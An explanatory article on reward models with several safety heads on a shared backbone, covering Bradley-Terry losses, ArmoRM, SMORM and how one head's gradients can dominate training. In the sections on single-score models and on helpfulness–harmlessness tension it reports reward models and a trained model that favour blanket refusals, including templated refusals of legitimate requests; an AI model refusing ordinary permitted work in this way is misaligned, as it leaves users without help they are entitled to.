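# Reward models with several safety heads on one backbone, and how to keep one head from dominating

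## What is a reward model with several safety heads?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response. Developers use reward models to train language models or to pick the best of several outputs. A reward model with several safety heads returns several scores, one for each separately labelled aspect of safety, such as privacy, toxicity or discrimination. It computes all of them in a single pass of the text through one language model. This takes little compute and lets developers see where a response went wrong. The scores are also linked, because they all draw on the same internal representation.

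### From human choices to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements of its answers. Training produces far more answers than people could judge, so developers fit a reward model to a limited set of judgements and use its scores in place of further human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of good answers written by about 40 contractors. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model of 6 billion parameters to predict the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its responses earned higher scores, with a penalty for drifting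 too far from its starting point.

Rankings are not yet scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%. A score difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), which is 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The score difference is the log odds of the preference. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If A leads by 1 and the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31; if the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's.

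The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues set the arbitrary zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also assumes that one number per response can account for everyone's choices. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", which seems about right, since the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons.

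### One backbone, three heads

Most reward models are built from ordinary language models. The developer replaces the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small new layer that produces a score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as the default architecture. The rest of the language model is called the backbone. It turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers called the hidden vector h, which is usually the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word). This vector has 5,120 entries in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 8,192 in a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

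The small new layer is the head. In a model with several heads, head k has its own list of weights w_k, as long as h, and a constant b_k. Its score is

r_k = w_k · h + b_k

The dot means multiplying each entry of h by the matching weight and adding the results. This linear head is standard, though some developers give each head an extra layer or two. The angle between two heads has a clear meaning only when both are linear. A head's only input is h, so no choice of weights can recover a fact about the response that the backbone left out of h.

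Suppose a user asks an assistant for a neighbour's home address and a joke about the neighbour's accent. The assistant gives the address but refuses to write the joke. To keep the arithmetic short, let h have three entries, (1, 2, −1). Higher scores mean safer.

- The privacy head has weights (−1, 0.5, 2) and a constant of 0. Its score is −1 + 1 − 2 = −2.
- The toxicity head has weights (0.5, 1, 0.5) and a constant of 0. Its score is 0.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.
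- The discrimination head has weights (1, 0.5, 0) and a constant of −0.5. Its score is 1 + 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5.

The reinforcement learning algorithm needs a single score for how good each response is, so the heads' scores have to be combined. This is called aggregation, and the simplest method is a weighted sum. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses weights that are never negative and add up to one. With a third of the weight on each head, the response above scores 0.5.

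Another response to the same request withholds the address but makes a mild joke about the accent. The heads might score it 1.5 for privacy, 0.5 for toxicity and −0.5 for discrimination.

| Response | Privacy | Toxicity | Discrimination | Sum, equal weights | Sum, half the weight on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the address, declines the joke | −2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Withholds the address, makes the joke | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

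With equal weights, the two responses tie, even though one reveals where someone lives. When privacy gets half of the weight, the response that doesn't reveal this leads by 0.875, which gives it a 71% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. The last two columns use the same heads with different weights.

### Why developers want separate scores

The tie in the table is the most obvious reason. Someone who sees only 0.5 and 0.5 cannot tell that one response failed on privacy and the other on discrimination, so they cannot correct either fault. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) make the same point about length in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. If a developer could see that 60% of a high score came from the response's length and 40% from its helpfulness, they could remove length's contribution to the score.

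Dimensions can also conflict. When users asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first in labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the team really cared about. A reward model with a single score learns whichever priority is in the labels. *Lecture 8* of the same course makes a similar point about RLHF in general, where multidimensional preferences get "squashed into one number". Safety dimensions can conflict with each other too. Among the ten rules that Li and colleagues use, one is that a response should condemn violence and another is that it should promote respectful and constructive communication. A furious condemnation could do well on the first and badly on the second. Separate heads do not settle such a conflict, but they leave the trade-off to the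 aggregation weights, which a developer can inspect and change.

Specific questions also seem easier for raters to answer than general ones. The InstructGPT contractors at first had to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Instead, the team asked separately whether the output denigrated a protected class, contained sexual content, or contained violent content. Li and colleagues likewise call a single overall quality grade extremely hard to give. Neither team measured the difficulty, so this is practitioners' experience and not an experimental result. For their own rule scores, Li and colleagues used a language model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, instead of human raters to grade each response from 0 to 1 on each rule.

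Whether separate heads make the final score more accurate depends on the backbone and on how the heads are weighted. Li and colleagues tested their models on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a public set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. With one backbone, ten equally weighted heads ranked 85.5% of the pairs correctly, against 82.7% for a single-head Bradley-Terry model from the same starting point. With another backbone, the single head did better, ranking 79.3% correctly against 77.7% for the equally weighted heads.

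There is somewhat better evidence that a single safety score can reward refusing everything. When Li and colleagues trained a single-head model from an ordinary Llama backbone, it correctly ranked 99% of pairs where the right answer was to refuse an offensive request, but only 13.6% of pairs where the right answer was to help with a harmless one. *Pragma-VL* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, found the same failure in a model trained against a single-head reward. The model learned to give templated refusals to harmful and legitimate requests alike, and its scores fell far below where they had started. A multi-head reward avoided this, though one of the two multi-head designs in the comparison brought only marginal improvement. These heads scored helpfulness and harmlessness, not several dimensions of safety, so the result applies to privacy and toxicity heads only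 by analogy.

### Why the heads share a backbone

Instead of using a shared backbone, a developer could train separate reward models for privacy, toxicity and discrimination. No model could then interfere with the others, but the main drawback is cost.

Nearly all the computation in a reward model happens in the backbone. Scoring a response with three separate models takes three forward passes (runs of the text through the network), while a shared backbone takes one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested their reward models with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. They used values of n up to 405. With n at 405, three separate models would need 1,215 passes per prompt.

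Sharing a backbone also saves memory. Three copies of a 70-billion-parameter backbone have 210 billion parameters in total. Using one copy with three linear heads adds only 24,579 parameters to the original 70 billion, if the backbone's hidden vector has 8,192 entries. More complex heads are still small. *SafeSpec* (2026) attaches a two-layer safety head to a backbone of the same size, and the head has about 33 million parameters, less than 0.05% of the total. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores research questions rather than safety, uses a small transformer as the head for each objective, and all the heads together take 300 megabytes of graphics memory.

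The other argument for sharing is that heads can benefit from each other's labels. Toxic and discriminatory responses have much in common, so what the backbone learns about insults from one head's labels can also help the other head. This could matter a lot because labels for fine-grained attributes are scarce. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a related model. On one backbone, they jointly trained a general preference head, using pairs, and a set of attribute heads, using ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. Each part did better than it had alone. On a 2-billion-parameter backbone with the smaller of two datasets, the preference head's average on RewardBench rose from 64.2 to 71.0. On a 7-billion-parameter backbone with the same data, the attribute heads' average rose from 66.0 to 79.9, and their score in the safety category rose from 54.3 to 83.6.

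The attribute heads' average score rose in all four combinations of backbone and data that Zhang and colleagues tried, but their score on the harder chat questions fell from 65.1 to 61.0 in one combination and from 50.0 to 48.3 in another. The team also offers a proof that joint training should help both parts. The proof assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, rise with the overall preference, which is reasonable for helpfulness and coherence but much less obvious for safety dimensions that conflict. The team did not test a model with one head per safety dimension.

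### Calibration and dominance

A head is calibrated if its scores agree with observed frequencies. Among all pairs where its scores predict a 73% preference for one response, raters should have chosen that response about 73% of the time. Ranking accuracy is a weaker property, the share of pairs in which the response that raters preferred has the higher score. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged, but a difference of 1 becomes a difference of 10, and the predicted preference rises from 73% to 99.995%. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training group 69.6% of the time. If they had assigned 99% probability to every prediction, they would have been just as accurate but badly miscalibrated. Similarly, if a head trained on yes-or-no safety labels gives a set of responses an 80% chance of being safe, about 80% of them should be safe.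 A model with several heads can also be miscalibrated between heads, when the same score corresponds to a mild lapse on one dimension and a serious one on another. It can also be miscalibrated jointly, when each head is calibrated on its own dimension but the model misestimates how often a response fails on two at once.

When several heads share a backbone and their scores are added together, one head can dominate in two ways. First, it can dominate the backbone during training. Each head's loss updates the shared parameters, so if the toxicity head's updates are much larger or more frequent than the others', h comes to represent toxicity well and privacy poorly. Second, it can dominate the combined score. If toxicity scores range from −20 to 20 and privacy scores range from −2 to 2, toxicity determines nearly every comparison even when the weights are equal and the privacy head is good.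 Keeping the backbone's parameters fixed while the heads train prevents the first problem but not the second.

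## How are the heads and the backbone trained?

Training starts with labels for each safety dimension. The developer then attaches the heads to a language model, chooses a loss that compares their scores with the labels, and decides which parameters to train. The choice of parameters matters most for preventing one head from dominating, because heads cannot affect each other's training when the backbone is frozen (its parameters stay fixed while the heads train).

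### Collecting the labels

Li and colleagues give each of their safety rules in two forms, one for grading a single response and one for choosing between two. For discrimination, the grading rule is that a response should not stereotype people by race, gender or sexual orientation. A rater choosing between two responses should accept the one that avoids such stereotypes.

Grades and pairwise choices hold different information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators grade each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then say which of two responses was better and by how much. In 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness grade, annotators still consistently preferred one response, which the grades alone would have missed. Keeping only the winner of each pair also loses information. Wang, Xiong and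 colleagues point out that a pair graded 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair graded 2 and 3.

People disagree a lot about such choices. Three to five annotators judged most pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, and their agreement was 0.489 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, then dropped the pairs where even those were far apart or averaged out to no preference. Agreement rose to 0.878, with 7,118 pairs left. This probably makes training cleaner, but it hurts calibration, because a model trained without the disputed pairs can't learn how often people disagree about them.

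Language models are cheaper raters. Li and colleagues had one grade both responses in about 70,000 pairs on every rule, so no label was missing. Zhang and colleagues worry that such grades pass the rater's biases on to the reward model. They note that a 2-billion-parameter backbone did better with 20,000 human-graded responses than with 240,000 graded by GPT models, scoring 55.8 against 50.6 on RewardBench. But their 7-billion-parameter backbone did better with the GPT grades, scoring 76.3 against 66.0, so their results don't favour either kind of rater.

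### Two losses and the scales they leave behind

Linear heads are simple to attach, and *You Only Judge Once* (2026) still treats them as the conventional design. Their weights typically start at random, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss.

With grades, the usual loss is squared error. If y_k is the response's grade on dimension k, the loss for that response is

L = Σ_k (r_k − y_k)²

where Σ_k means adding up over the heads. With choices, each head gets its own Bradley-Terry loss:

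L = Σ_k −log σ(r_k(winner on k) − r_k(loser on k))

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is shorthand for the Bradley-Terry formula. The winning response can differ between dimensions. In the earlier example of the neighbour's address, the response that withholds the address wins on privacy but loses on toxicity.

For example, the privacy head might score the response that reveals the address at 0.3 and the other at 0.6, when their grades are 0 and 1. The squared errors are 0.09 and 0.16, and training moves each score towards its grade and stops there. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0.3 corresponds to a 57% predicted preference for the safer response and a loss of 0.55. If raters always pick the safer response, widening the gap always lowers the loss, to 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. If only 75% of raters pick the safer response in pairs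 like this one, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.1, the log odds of 75%.

So squared error leaves scores on the scale of the grades, while Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary zero point and a scale that depends on how consistent the labels are and how long training runs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues saw this in practice. Their regression models mostly stayed within the 0 to 4 range of the grades. Their best pairwise model started from one of those regression models and ended up with scores from −33.50 to 2.654 on RewardBench. (Its last step extrapolated the weights past their trained values, so the loss may not account for all of that range.)

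Squared error and the Bradley-Terry loss can both produce calibrated scores, but the scores estimate different quantities. With yes-or-no labels, squared error is lowest when the score equals the share of similar responses labelled safe, so the score estimates a probability. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the gap between two scores estimates the log odds that one response is preferred to the other. Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to regression scores can therefore give the wrong preference probability. If a regression head perfectly predicts grades of 0 and 1 for two responses, the gap is 1, which the formula converts to a 73% preference even if every rater agrees.

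The choice between regression and a pairwise loss seems to matter little for ranking accuracy. Using a 70-billion-parameter Llama backbone and matched data, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues scored 93.0 on RewardBench with regression on helpfulness grades. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5, and multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference raised that to 92.7. Regression followed by the strength-weighted pairwise loss scored 93.7. The pairwise models had one head for overall preference, and nobody has shown that the choice matters as little when each safety dimension has its own pairwise loss.

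### Missing labels

Few datasets grade every response on every dimension. Developers therefore combine datasets and skip the gaps, which is called masking. Let m_k be 1 if the response has a label for dimension k and 0 if it doesn't. The loss becomes

L = Σ_k m_k (r_k − y_k)²

When a response has no label for a head, that head adds nothing to the loss. A cooking answer from a helpfulness dataset has no safety label, and filling in 0 would train the safety head to score the recipe as dangerous.

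ArmoRM, the reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues built in 2024, shows how uneven the result can be. It has 19 heads and draws on eight datasets:

| Dataset | Graded examples | Heads it trains |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | 5, including honesty and truthfulness |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | 1, overall score |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | 5, for code |
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | 5, including verbosity |
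| BeaverTails | 30,000 | 1, safe or unsafe |
| Capybara | 15,000 | 1, overall quality |
| OpenOrca | 13,000 | 1, overall grade |
| Math-Preference | 2,400 | none of its own; adds to UltraFeedback's instruction-following head |

That makes about 1.9 million grades, of which the safety head gets 30,000, or 1.6%. In a random batch of 1,000 examples, about 410 would train each UltraFeedback head, 51 the safety head and 22 the OpenOrca head. If the backbone is also being trained, the heads with more labels change it more often. If the backbone is frozen, having few labels only makes a head's own weights noisier. ArmoRM's hidden vector has 4,096 entries, so the OpenOrca head has about three labels for each of its weights, while an UltraFeedback head has nearly 60.

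The team also rescaled all the grades to run from 0 to 1, since HelpSteer grades run from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback grades from 1 to 10. In BeaverTails, 1 stands for safe and 0 for unsafe. The same score can still mean different things from different heads. A 0.75 from the safety head estimates a 75% chance that a rater would call the response safe, whereas a 0.75 from the HelpSteer helpfulness head predicts a grade of 3 out of 4. Wang, Xiong and colleagues used separate heads for the HelpSteer and UltraFeedback helpfulness grades for a similar reason. About 200 people had graded HelpSteer and GPT-4 had graded UltraFeedback, under different instructions.

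### ArmoRM: 19 heads on a frozen backbone

ArmoRM's backbone is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that other researchers had already trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model. A single linear layer with 77,824 weights maps the backbone's 4,096 features to 19 scores, one per head. The paper's general loss formula also allows the backbone to be updated, but the team kept it frozen in the experiment. They ran the text through the backbone, saved the hidden vectors, and fitted the heads on a CPU with standard linear regression.

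Freezing has a precise mathematical consequence. The weights that minimise squared error for head k are

w_k = (Σ h hᵀ)⁻¹ Σ h y_k

where both sums run over the examples with a label for k (as long as there are enough varied examples for the inverse to exist). No other head's labels or weights appear in the formula. Someone could delete 18 of the 19 heads and the last one would come out exactly the same. So no head can dominate the backbone in this design. By the same logic, no head can learn anything from another head's labels, and none can use a fact about the response that the backbone had already thrown away.

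Freezing the backbone can reduce accuracy substantially. Zhang and colleagues compared a frozen and a trainable backbone for a single preference head on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. With 400,000 training pairs, the frozen version ranked 63.8% of held-out pairs correctly and the trainable version 72.1%. With 40,000 pairs the gap was smaller, 63.9% against 68.8%. Freezing probably reduced ArmoRM's accuracy less, because its backbone had already learned to tell good responses from bad ones, while the Gemma model was an ordinary chat model. Developers can also freeze part of a model. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a reward model for text, images, video and audio, keeps its vision and audio encoders fixed and updates the language model and the head. *Pragma-VL* trains the backbone and two heads together, then freezes them while training a final head to combine the scores.

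ArmoRM combines its scores with a gating network, a small network that sets the aggregation weights for each prompt without using the response. Its input is the backbone's hidden vector at the end of the prompt, which the model already computes. The network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. It can therefore put most of the weight on safety when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and on correctness when the prompt is a maths problem.

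Before applying the weights, Wang, Xiong and colleagues dealt with length. Most of the 19 scores rose with the verbosity score, and a sum with no negative weights would inherit that. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i r_verbosity

They chose each λ_i so that the adjusted score had zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. For linear heads, this means replacing the weight vector w_i with w_i − λ_i w_verbosity. This adjustment removes the correlation between scores on one set of responses, but it does not determine the angle between the new weights and the verbosity weights.

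The team then trained the gate on about a million preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping the backbone and heads frozen. Because the regression scores run from about 0 to 1, they multiplied the combined score by a trainable factor that started at 100. At that starting value, a lead of 0.02 gives a predicted preference of 88%, compared with 50.5% without the factor.

The finished model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. Its safety score rose from 87.8 to 92.2, and its score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to having separate heads, since the gate added parameters and training pairs, and the paper reports no version with fixed weights. ArmoRM also has only one safety head, so its results provide little evidence about how privacy and toxicity heads work together.

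### SMORM: preference and attribute heads trained together

The main case for letting the heads train the backbone jointly comes from SMORM, the model in which Zhang and colleagues combined a preference head with attribute heads. With weights w_S for the preference head and w_k for each attribute head, its loss adds the two kinds together:

L = −log σ(w_S · h_winner − w_S · h_loser) + Σ_k (w_k · h − y_k)²

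The first part averages over preference pairs and the second over graded responses. The pairs and the graded responses can come from different datasets. At test time, a developer can use the preference head, the mean of the attribute heads, or the average of both.

Zhang and colleagues offer three theoretical results in its favour. One links the two losses. The curve σ is never steeper than 1/4, so an error in a score difference causes at most a quarter as large an error in the predicted probability. From this they derive that

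average error in preference probability ≤ ¼ √(2 × mean squared error of the scores)

If the scores have a mean squared error of 0.04, the predicted preferences are off by at most 10 percentage points on average, or 7 if the errors on the two responses don't tend to go in opposite directions. Accurate preferences don't guarantee accurate scores, however. Adding 5 to every score in a perfect set leaves the preferences perfect but raises the mean squared error from 0 to 25. The bound compares a head only with its own true scores, so by itself it gives no reason to think that one head helps another.

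The next result is a lower bound on the average attribute score, which is at least c times the preference score minus a constant ε. It requires hidden vectors of limited length that vary in every direction, heads that have reached their best possible weights, and attribute grades whose sum rises with the preference score. I think this result is weaker than it looks, because ε grows as the hidden vectors vary less in their least varied direction, and with thousands of features that could make the bound too low to matter. The proof also takes the hidden vectors as given, so it would hold just as well on a frozen backbone and isn't really an argument for joint training.

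The proof mentioned earlier, that joint training should help both parts, uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Each extra head adds information about the shared backbone, so the estimates of the backbone's parameters vary less from one training set to another, and every head's expected error falls. The proof assumes that a single setting of the backbone is right for all the heads and that training finds it, given enough data. It also assumes that bias, the error that doesn't come from data sampling, is about zero. This excludes cases such as a backbone that favours toxicity and makes the privacy head less accurate. The proof therefore shows that joint training helps when the heads don't compete for the backbone, but it doesn't cover competing heads.

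The experiments are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained SMORM on two backbones, each with two sets of data: 400,000 preference pairs with UltraFeedback's GPT grades, and 40,000 pairs with HelpSteer2's 20,000 human-graded responses. For comparison, they trained attribute heads alone, but they took the figures for a preference head alone from an earlier paper by Yang and colleagues. Differences in how the two teams trained their models may therefore account for part of the preference head's gain. These are the RewardBench averages:

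| Backbone and pairs | Preference head alone | Preference head, joint | Attribute heads alone | Attribute heads, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| 2 billion, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| 7 billion, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| 7 billion, 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The preference head improves in every row, and on each backbone it gains more with the smaller dataset. On the 7-billion-parameter backbone, its safety score rose from 64.9 to 80.5 with 40,000 pairs but fell from 86.7 to 85.9 with 400,000. This fits the idea that extra heads mostly make up for scarce data.

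Some of the attribute heads' gain comes from more data, because joint training gives their backbone tens or hundreds of thousands of extra pairs. One experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Llama backbone controlled for this by turning the attribute grades themselves into preference pairs, so that joint training used no new labels. The attribute heads' average still rose from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. Guessing would score about 50, so the heads started near chance and were still poor after improving.

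Some evidence also suggests how the preference head helps. The team examined pairs of responses that share a style but differ in a key fact, so their verbosity and complexity scores should barely differ. When the attribute heads were trained alone, the gap in complexity scores had a variance of 1.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness, so noise about style could outweigh the difference in helpfulness. After joint training, the variances were 0.11 for complexity and 0.62 for helpfulness.

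Language models trained against the preference head also benefited. GPT-4o compared their answers to 500 prompts with those of models trained against an ordinary single-head reward model, and chose SMORM's in 75.7% of cases with the smaller dataset and 71.3% with the larger. Continuing to train the backbone to generate text can also improve it, as in GRM, the method Yang and colleagues proposed. By their figures, GRM's best variant in each setting came within 0.3 to 1.5 points of SMORM's preference head on RewardBench.

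A strong backbone may gain less from training on several attributes. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model on all five HelpSteer2 attributes, it scored 92.4 on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0 it scored when trained on helpfulness alone. None of the five attributes measures safety. The HelpSteer2 team excluded unsafe content from the data, so the attribute heads trained on it had no graded examples of dangerous answers. Their gains on safety pairs must therefore come largely from the preference data.

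The relative weight of the two parts of the loss also affects how well the heads perform. SMORM weights them equally by default, and Zhang and colleagues also tried multiplying the attribute part by 0.01, 0.1 and 10. At 0.1 and at the default of 1, both kinds of head did better than their separately trained versions. The attribute heads did slightly worse than their separately trained versions at 0.01, as did the preference head at 10.

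## How does one head come to dominate the backbone?

SMORM's preference head did worse than a separately trained one when the attribute heads' loss had ten times its usual weight. A head's gradient lists how much its loss would change if each entry of the hidden vector, or each parameter of the backbone, increased slightly. Training adds the heads' gradients together and moves the backbone's parameters in the opposite direction. If one head's gradient is much larger than the others, the backbone mostly learns to reduce that head's loss, which can leave the other heads less accurate.

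### What makes a head's gradient large

Give each head's squared error a weight λ_k, so that its loss on one response is λ_k (r_k − y_k)². The score is r_k = w_k · h + b_k, so the gradient with respect to the hidden vector is

g_k = 2 λ_k (r_k − y_k) w_k

This gradient always lies along the head's own weight vector, w_k. Its size is 2 × loss weight × |r_k − y_k| × ‖w_k‖, where r_k − y_k is the residual (the head's error) and ‖w_k‖ is the norm (length) of w_k. From h backwards, the same calculation turns each head's gradient into parameter updates.

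Suppose both loss weights are 1. The toxicity head's score is off by 1.0 and its weight vector has norm 2, so its gradient has size 4. The privacy head's score is off by 0.2 and its weight vector has norm 0.5, so its gradient has size 0.2. The toxicity head's gradient is 20 times as large because its error is 5 times as large and its weight norm is 4 times as large.

The number of labels matters too, because gradients add up over a batch. A random batch from ArmoRM's training data would hold about eight times as many labels for each UltraFeedback head as for the safety head. If the toxicity head in the example also had eight times as many labels as the privacy head, its total gradient could be 160 times as large.

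The scale of a head's grades strongly affects its influence on the backbone. Stretching the grades from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 1 to 10 makes the head's residuals 9 times as large. The head also needs weights 9 times as large to produce the new scores. Once it has learned them, the gradient it sends to the backbone is 81 times as large, even though the labels contain no new information. This is a good reason to put all the grades on one scale before training, as the ArmoRM team did.

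With the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient on the winner's hidden vector is −λ_k (1 − p_k) w_k, where p_k is the probability that head k gave to the rater's choice. The loser's hidden vector gets the same gradient with the opposite sign. The factor 1 − p_k can't exceed 1, so one strange label has a limited effect, but nothing limits the norm of w_k. The factor also shrinks as the head learns, from 0.43 when the winner's score leads by 0.3 to 0.018 when it leads by 4. An easy dimension may therefore have the largest gradients early in training and very small ones later.

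A head with unreliable labels can send large gradients to the backbone without steering it in a consistent direction. If raters split 75 to 25 on a kind of pair, a perfectly calibrated head still has a gradient factor of 0.25 on three quarters of these pairs and 0.75, in the opposite direction, on the rest. These gradients cancel on average, but they add noise to the backbone's update in every batch.

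Adam, a widely used optimiser, doesn't fix the imbalance between heads. It rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, which is the sum of the heads' gradients, so each head's share stays the same.

### When gradients conflict

A large gradient from the toxicity head doesn't harm the privacy head if both need the same change to the backbone. Their gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90°, so that a small step that follows one head's gradient to lower its loss raises the other head's loss.

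A hidden vector with only two entries can show the effect, using the sizes from the last example. The toxicity head has weights (2, 0) and its score is too low by 1. The privacy head has weights (0.3, 0.4) and its score is too high by 0.2. Their gradients are (−4, 0) and (0.12, 0.16). For simplicity, we assume that training updates the hidden vector directly by subtracting a tenth of the summed gradient, which changes the vector by (0.388, −0.016).

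The toxicity score rises by 0.776, which removes most of its error. The privacy score rises by 0.11, which increases its error from 0.2 to 0.31. Acting alone, the privacy head would have reduced its error to 0.19. The total loss still falls from 1.04 to 0.15, so the step looks very successful to a developer who watches only the total.

Whether two heads' gradients conflict depends on the signs of their errors as well as the angle between their weight vectors. When the weights point in similar directions, the gradients reinforce each other if the errors have the same sign and interfere if the signs differ. If the privacy score had been too low by 0.2, the same two heads would have pushed the backbone in similar directions, and the privacy error would have shrunk to 0.07.

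If two heads' weight vectors are orthogonal, moving the hidden vector h along one of them doesn't change the other head's score. An orthogonality penalty pushes the weight vectors towards this, but it can't rule out interference in a real backbone because training changes the parameters, not h directly. A parameter update made to train one head usually shifts h in other directions too, and it also changes the hidden vectors of every other response.

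Some conflict between gradients is normal in any training run, even between two batches of labels for the same head. It does lasting damage when updates to the backbone repeatedly work against the same head, which is most likely when that head's gradients are much smaller than the others'. Methods that rebalance losses or gradients address this difference in size.

### When all the heads learn the same thing

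The backbone can also underrepresent a dimension even when every head's gradient is the same size. Safe responses tend to be good in several ways at once. For example, a polite refusal avoids insults, reveals no addresses and repeats no stereotypes. So one broad feature, "generally good response", may predict most of the labels for every head.

Call the direction of that feature u, and suppose that each head's weight vector is close to a multiple of it, a_k u. With equal loss weights, the summed gradient is

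2 [Σ_k a_k (r_k − y_k)] u

The bracket is a single number, so however many heads there are, the backbone learns only whether the response should move up or down along u. It gets no signal to separate a response that leaks an address from one that contains a slur. The process can also reinforce itself, because strengthening u makes it an even easier feature for each head to use. No head dominates in this case, so a comparison of gradient sizes would not reveal the problem.

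There is some evidence that reward models represent different qualities in similar directions. Nadaf (2026) presents *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the internals of reward models, and tries it on two models with 8 billion parameters, ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward. Nadaf compared each model's directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The angles between pairs ranged from about 17° to 70° in ArmoRM and from about 23° to 58° in Skywork. Skywork's four directions describe how the model's internal state differs between better and worse responses. They can't be the weights of separate heads, because Skywork has only one head.

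Similar directions may also be correct. If unsafe responses in the data really are less helpful, a good model should reflect that. The angles don't show whether the backbone has merged two qualities or learned a true correlation.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one backbone

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) report the most direct experiment on interference inside reward models. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful response in the other. For each of six backbones (three sizes each of SmolLM2 and GPT-2), they trained a helpfulness model, a harmlessness model and a mixed model that learned from both parts, each with three random seeds.

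All of these models, including the mixed one, have a single head that outputs one scalar score. The study therefore shows interference between two objectives in a shared backbone, not between heads. The mixed model has to express both objectives in one number, so some of its losses might disappear if each objective had its own head.

Tanwar and Atanasova tested the models on tasks from RewardBench and two similar benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of items each kind of model got right. The two averages weight every task equally.

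| Task | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | 95.8 | 0.2 | 41.6 |
| Refuse offensive requests | 99.0 | 18.7 | 87.0 |
| Answer harmless requests that sound harmful | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |
| Choose the better general answer (AlpacaEval, easy) | 17.8 | 87.4 | 88.4 |
| Average of 8 harmlessness tasks | 70.8 | 30.5 | 60.6 |
| Average of 17 helpfulness tasks | 43.9 | 51.3 | 50.3 |

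The mixed model scored one point lower than the helpfulness specialist on helpfulness tasks and ten points lower than the harmlessness specialist on harmlessness tasks. The harmlessness specialist is a poor baseline for judging whether helpfulness dominates, because it scores refusals higher almost everywhere, so it is nearly perfect when refusing is right and fails when answering is right. The mixed model did somewhat worse in the first case and much better in the second. Its fall from 95.8% to 41.6% on dangerous requests is harder to justify, since it was trained on all of the specialist's data. Tanwar and Atanasova did not measure gradients, so the cause could be gradient conflict, different numbers of pairs, or the limits of small backbones.

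The mixed model's scores were also closer to zero, even on pairs it ranked correctly. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign of weaker calibration, but smaller score differences only mean less confident predictions, which may be better or worse calibrated.

Tanwar and Atanasova ranked the backbones' neurons (single units in the network) by average activation on each objective's data and took the top tenth. They then ablated these neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Ablating the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness models lowered scores on harmlessness tasks by more than 12 points and slightly raised scores on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness models lowered scores on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points and raised scores on harmlessness tasks by about 5. They conclude that each set of neurons supports one objective and suppresses the other.

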